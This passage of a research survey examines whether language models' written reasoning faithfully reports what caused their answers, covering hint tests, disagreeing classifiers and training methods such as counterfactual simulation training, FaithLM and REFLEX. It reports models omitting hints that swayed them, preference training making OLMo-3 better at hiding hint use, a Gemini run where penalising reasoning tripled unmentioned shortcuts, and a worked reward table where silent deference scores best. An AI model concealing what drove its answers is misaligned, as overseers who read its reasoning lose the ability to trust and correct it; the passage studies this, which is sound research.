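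In all seven models tested, classifiers could easily recognise justifications written to order when they were trained on the same kind of case. But a classifier trained on these justifications did no better than chance on the experts' cases. For Llama, a classifier trained on hinted mathematics problems did better than chance on wrong answers that the experts had labelled unfaithful, with an average AUROC of 0.616 across the model's layers. For Qwen it did not, although one trained on hinted logic questions did. The cases that are easiest to construct may be a poor substitute for unfaithfulness that arises by itself, but the comparison can't settle this because the experts' labels are also uncertain.

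### Three ways to count a mention

In a hint test the cause is known, but someone or something still has to decide whether a rationale acknowledges it. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 chains of thought from 12 models, all from cases where a hint had changed the answer:

- A search for 38 patterns of words found acknowledgements in 74.4% of cases.
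- The same search, followed by a vote of three language models on the cases it had missed, found them in 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which had to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, found them in 69.7%.

The gap between the search with a vote and Claude depends on the type of hint.

| Hint | Search and vote | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's or user's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
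| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Hidden data attached to the question | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Code for grading the answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer | 88.4% | 79.4% |

For opinions, 883 chains counted as acknowledgements under the search and vote but not under Claude, and only 2 the other way round. A typical chain mentions that the professor suggested B, then contains an analysis of the chemistry, described as careful, that also arrives at B. The search picks up the mention of the professor, while Claude judges that the analysis is the model's real reason and the professor's suggestion is incidental.

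Young considers both readings defensible. Claude's standard seems better for a reader who wants to know why the model answered B. The model had given another answer without the hint, so a chain that mentions the professor but then presents B as an independent result misstates the cause. A mention is enough for a reader who only wants a warning that the prompt contained an opinion. Claude can also be too lenient, as when it accepted a remark about the "expected format" as an acknowledgement of hidden data.

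Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the requirement of faithfulness leaves such choices open. They discuss explanations that mark or weight parts of the input, but their argument also applies to prose explanations. One common criterion is whether the marked parts are enough to produce the answer, and another is whether the answer loses support without them. These criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues want evaluators to justify their choice of criterion by the explanation's purpose, such as telling a rejected borrower the main reasons for the refusal.

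No one has checked Young's classifiers, or the choice between them, against human labels on these chains, and a classifier can seem more accurate than it is. In Zaman and Srivastava's later work on hints, the judge model's labels matched the researchers' own 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real.

### Which findings from hint tests hold up

Rates of acknowledgement from different studies can't be compared directly. For DeepSeek R1, Chen and colleagues reported 39%, while Young's search-and-vote classifier gives 94.8% and Claude as the classifier gives 74.8%. The studies also used different prompts and versions of the model, so the difference in classifiers may not explain the whole gap.

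Rankings of models are only partly reliable. Qwen3.5-27B comes first of 12 under the search and vote and seventh under Claude, and OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale is in the top two under both, however, and Seed-1.6-Flash is last under both. This also weakens a kind of check that *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) uses for its measures, which is whether they put two models in the same order as the models' rates of acknowledgement. (One of its measures reversed that order.)

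Comparisons between types of hint need similar caution. Chua and Evans found that R1 acknowledged a professor's opinion far more often than other hints. In Young's data, opinions have the highest acknowledgement rate of the five hint types under the search and vote, but the second lowest under Claude. The finding that models seldom acknowledge being swayed by their own earlier answer is more reliable, because that hint has one of the two lowest rates under both methods.

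Even allowing for errors in the measures, models sometimes fail to acknowledge hints that appear to have changed their answers. In 1,069 of Young's cases (10.4%), neither the search and vote nor Claude found any acknowledgement of such a hint, and in 37% at least one of them found none. Missed mentions are also unlikely to explain very low rates. After Chen and colleagues rewarded a model for following hints, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time in most settings. Even if their classifier had missed two of every three mentions, the true rate would be at most about 6%.

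Another weakness is that a model may not have used the hint it appears to have used. Angdembay and colleagues gave models hints towards the correct answer on problems they had got wrong, and kept the cases in which the model then answered correctly without mentioning the hint. When asked again without the hint, the models solved 59% of these problems. The hint may therefore have made no difference in many of these cases, and a rationale that left it out would then be accurate. Young's hints towards wrong answers are less prone to this problem, because a model is less likely to reach a particular wrong answer by chance. Young also used settings that minimise random variation. Repeating each question many times with and without the hint would show how much the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer, but not which individual rationales left out the real cause of the answer.

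## Can models be trained to give faithful rationales?

Dhoot and colleagues found that preference training made OLMo-3 better at hiding its use of hints, so different training might reverse this. But a developer would need a score to reward, and no available score directly measures whether an explanation is faithful to the decision. Researchers have instead rewarded easier measures, such as how well the reasoning predicts the model's other answers or how strongly an explanation supports the verdict. These scores can rise without any gain in faithfulness, so the most important results come from tests that were not used in training.

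### Rewarding reasoning that predicts other answers

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turn simulatability into a training signal. With hints, their method works like this:

1. The model answers a two-option question with a hint, and again without it.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the hinted question, the reasoning and the answer. It predicts the answer to the question without the hint.
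3. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful. If it is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning, in up to ten attempts, until the simulator gets it right.
4. Training makes the faithful text more likely and the unfaithful text less likely.

Leaving out a small constant, the training error is

L = −R · log p(faithful text) − 0.4 · R · log(1 − p(unfaithful text))

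The weight R is larger when the reasoning changes whether the simulator is right, compared with a simulator that gets only the answer.

The method discourages models from hiding that they followed a hint, but not from following it. One physics question asks how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive, and a planted note marks "four times as much" as correct. Before training, gpt-oss-120b simply stated that this was the answer. After training, it worked out that the force would double and wrote that the note "seems wrong physically", but still gave the note's answer.

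Hase and Potts score the simulator with

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

A model can't raise its score by attributing its answer to the hint every time, because the second share then falls to zero. On general-knowledge questions, training raised gpt-oss-120b's score by about 35 points out of 100. Training raised Qwen3-235B's score by 36 points, compared with 11 for describing the test in the prompt.

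The improvement carried over to new hints and new subjects. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 35 to 70 on six hints not used in its training. A smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, was trained on general-knowledge questions, and its score rose from 55 to 90 on science questions and from 25 to 72 on medical exams.

Training did not generalise well for every kind of hint. Some hints count against an option, such as a note that marks it as incorrect. After training on these hints, Qwen3-235B fit the training examples perfectly, but its score on new questions rose only from 53 to 57. Hase and Potts suspect that the model has trouble with negation.

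The gain was also much smaller, about 2 points of accuracy, when the researchers replaced hints with ordinary changes to a question, such as asking for the least instead of the most. On two of four datasets, the simulator improved mainly because the model's answers became easier to predict, not because its reasoning became more informative. Training on hints didn't help with the changed questions, or vice versa.

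A further experiment, in which the researchers moved the hint to the second question, suggests why. The model had to explain in advance how a hint would affect it, and it ended up guessing which hint to discuss. A fact-checking system has the same difficulty, because its readers may wonder what would have happened with a 20% rise, a different source or no economist's endorsement. A short rationale can't cover every possible change, and a planted hint makes it unusually easy to choose which one to discuss.

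### Learning from experiments on the model's own behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the results of their prompt-editing experiments, using two kinds of target. For the first, the model received its own earlier reply and a proposed edit to the prompt, and had to predict, yes or no, whether the edit would change its behaviour.

Both trained models could also do this on new cases, including conversations from a source that the training hadn't used, about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. They also improved on planted hints, which the training didn't target. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered that removing a user's opinion on a moral dilemma would change its verdict. After training, it said so in 82% of cases where this was true and 9% of cases where it wasn't. But a correct "yes" isn't a rationale, because the person asking has already thought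 of the possible cause.

The second target was an explanation. Models learned to imitate reports that listed the causes of a behaviour and the experiments supporting each cause. The table shows how often the resulting explanations attributed the model's verdict on a moral dilemma to the user's opinion.

| Model | When the opinion had changed the verdict | When it had not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 1% | 1% |
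| Qwen3-8B, after | 84% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, before training | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, after | 61% | 31% |

The smaller model learned to attribute its answer to the opinion almost regardless of whether the opinion had affected it, so a hint test that counted only mentions would show a misleading improvement, from 1% to 84%. The larger model did learn, to some extent, to distinguish cases where the opinion mattered from cases where it didn't.

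On the oddities found in ordinary conversations, the trained explanations helped weak simulators predict the effects of edits but made strong ones less accurate. The strong simulators already predicted well from the transcript, and the explanations misled them with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The reports used as training targets may have encouraged such claims, because they typically include experimental results, such as an error becoming rare after someone renamed two inputs. A model explaining a new reply has run no experiments, so it may learn to state findings like these without evidence.

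Hase and Potts avoid this problem because their signal depends on whether the prediction comes true. But the two studies also used different behaviours and models, so the contrast doesn't prove that the choice of signal made the difference.

### Contradicting the explanation

Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FaithLM*, score an explanation by telling the model the opposite and measuring how far its answer moves:

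score = f(question) − f(question, with the opposite of the explanation)

Here f is the model's output, such as the probability of its original answer. An earlier version of the paper, *FaithLM* (2024), gives the example of a model that answers "no" when asked whether the positive poles of two magnets attract each other, because similar poles repel. When the prompt states that similar poles attract, the model changes its answer to "yes". In the bus-fare case, "ridership rose 20%, not 12%" should reverse the verdict but "no new routes opened" should not, so the score would be higher for the right rationale.

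The method searches for better explanations without retraining the model. In the 2024 version, a separate model, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2, writes an explanation for a small model's answer. It then receives its past attempts with their scores and tries again, for up to 20 rounds or until contradicting the explanation reverses the answer.

Scores rose well above those of ordinary self-explanations on all three datasets, but the search was maximising this score. Repeated attempts can also succeed by luck. If each contradiction had a 5% chance of reversing the answer for an unrelated reason, at least one of 20 independent attempts would do so 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). An explanation that merely restates the verdict could also score very well, since a model given "the claim is true" may output that verdict.

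The other tests don't settle whether the explanations became more faithful. The explanations became more similar to ones that people had written, which is evidence of plausibility. The researchers also searched for better prompts for requesting explanations, and these prompts still beat handwritten ones on new datasets of the same type, though again on the same score.

### Rewarding support for the verdict

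An explanation that argues against its own verdict is plainly defective. Zhao and Daumé, in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, measure how strongly an explanation supports a prediction by extending a statistical idea called the weight of evidence. In its basic form, this is

weight = log [P(explanation | verdict) / P(explanation | the other verdict)]

A positive weight means that the explanation fits the verdict better than the alternative. More than 62% of the explanations analysed lacked this consistency. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected explanations improved consistency in three model families.

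Consistency is only a step towards faithfulness, as their title implies. If a rationale is rewarded only for supporting the verdict, "the city never cut its fares" will score at least as well as "the rise was 12%, not 20%", because it supports the verdict "false" at least as strongly.

In *REFLEX*, Kong and colleagues pursue agreement by adjusting a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Their method has four steps:

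1. Fine-tune a model to produce verdicts and explanations from claims, using explanations by human fact-checkers.
2. Find the training claims on which fine-tuning corrected a wrong verdict or spoiled a right one.
3. Use these cases to find directions in the activations, and choose the one that most raises the probability of the correct verdict when the researchers push the model along it or away from it.
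4. Remove stretches of the explanation whose activations point against the chosen direction.

With Llama 2 7B, the method raised macro F1 on RAW-FC, a fact-checking dataset, from 60.6 to 65.0 out of 100. It needed only 465 selected examples. On average, ChatGPT rated the explanations as less misleading than before (1.79, down from 1.90) and about as sound (4.83, up from 4.82).

The first rating measures whether the explanation agrees with the truth label, and the second measures whether its argument is logical and well grounded. Neither is evidence about what caused a verdict. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that they use "faithful" to mean consistent with the context.

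The verdict gains didn't transfer reliably either. Directions learned on RAW-FC raised Llama's macro F1 on another dataset, LIAR-RAW, by 7.5 points. The other three transfers, which went from LIAR-RAW to RAW-FC or used Qwen 3, lowered macro F1 by 1.6, 13.4 and 17.3 points.

### The case for doing without evidence

*REFLEX* gives the model no retrieved evidence on these two datasets. Kong and colleagues argue that searching takes time, which matters when a false story is spreading, and that the results may contain misinformation or lead the model to hallucinate. They think that a model already knows many of the relevant facts and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use them. They also point to their results after fine-tuning, given here as macro F1:

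| The model receives → it learns to produce | Llama 2, RAW-FC | Llama 2, LIAR-RAW | Qwen 3, RAW-FC | Qwen 3, LIAR-RAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim → verdict | 26.4 | 37.2 | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| Claim and evidence → verdict | 44.9 | 40.2 | 63.2 | 42.3 |
| Claim → verdict and explanation | 60.6 | 43.1 | 58.4 | 46.7 |

Learning from explanations without evidence beat learning from evidence without explanations in three of four cases, but this comparison changes both the evidence and the explanations. The first two rows differ only in the evidence, which helped every time after fine-tuning, though it lowered Llama's scores before fine-tuning. A fair test of the argument would add evidence to the third row.

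Even if the verdicts were equally accurate, readers would lose the main benefit of a summary, which is having a source to check it against. Steering could not supply the 12% figure to a model whose training ended before the transport authority published its report. Kong and colleagues recognise that a model's knowledge goes out of date, and suggest that similar edits to its activations could update that knowledge.

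### When training teaches a model to leave things out

Training on a model's written reasoning can backfire. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied, by mistake, to the model's reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored the model by reading its reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise a model's written reasoning.

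Invented numbers can illustrate the incentive. Suppose training gives a fact-checking model 1 point for each correct verdict and deducts half a point if its reasoning mentions following someone's opinion. The model is right 70% of the time when it works from the evidence and 90% of the time when it follows an economist's opinion.

| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Works from the evidence | 0.7 |
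| Follows the economist and writes that it did | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Follows the economist and leaves it out | 0.9 |

The penalty makes open deference the worst choice but leaves silent deference the best. To discourage deference itself, the developer would have to detect it without relying on the text, for example by removing the economist and checking whether the verdict changes.

Hase and Potts's method includes such a check, which reverses the incentive. If the model leaves out a hint that changed its answer, the simulator will probably make a wrong prediction, and training will make that reasoning less likely. The check covers only the influences that the training varies. The training signal can also affect the model's answers. The examples with the greatest weight are mostly those in which the hint changed the answer, so setting that weight too high can teach the model to follow hints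 more often.

Rewards for agreement are more prone to this problem. "I followed the economist" supports a verdict less strongly than a paragraph about fares and ridership does, so a reward for support would favour leaving the economist out. The last step of *REFLEX* carries a related risk, because text that fits poorly with the correct verdict may show how the model went wrong. *FaithLM* doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't teach the model to conceal anything, but it can still select a misleading explanation.

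A developer can also train explanations separately from the reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues trained models only to answer a follow-up question about a reply the models had already given. In one version, they added a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour on ordinary conversations, which kept that behaviour almost unchanged. The predictions became no more accurate, but the training put little pressure on the original reasoning, so a monitor could still compare that reasoning with the model's later explanation.
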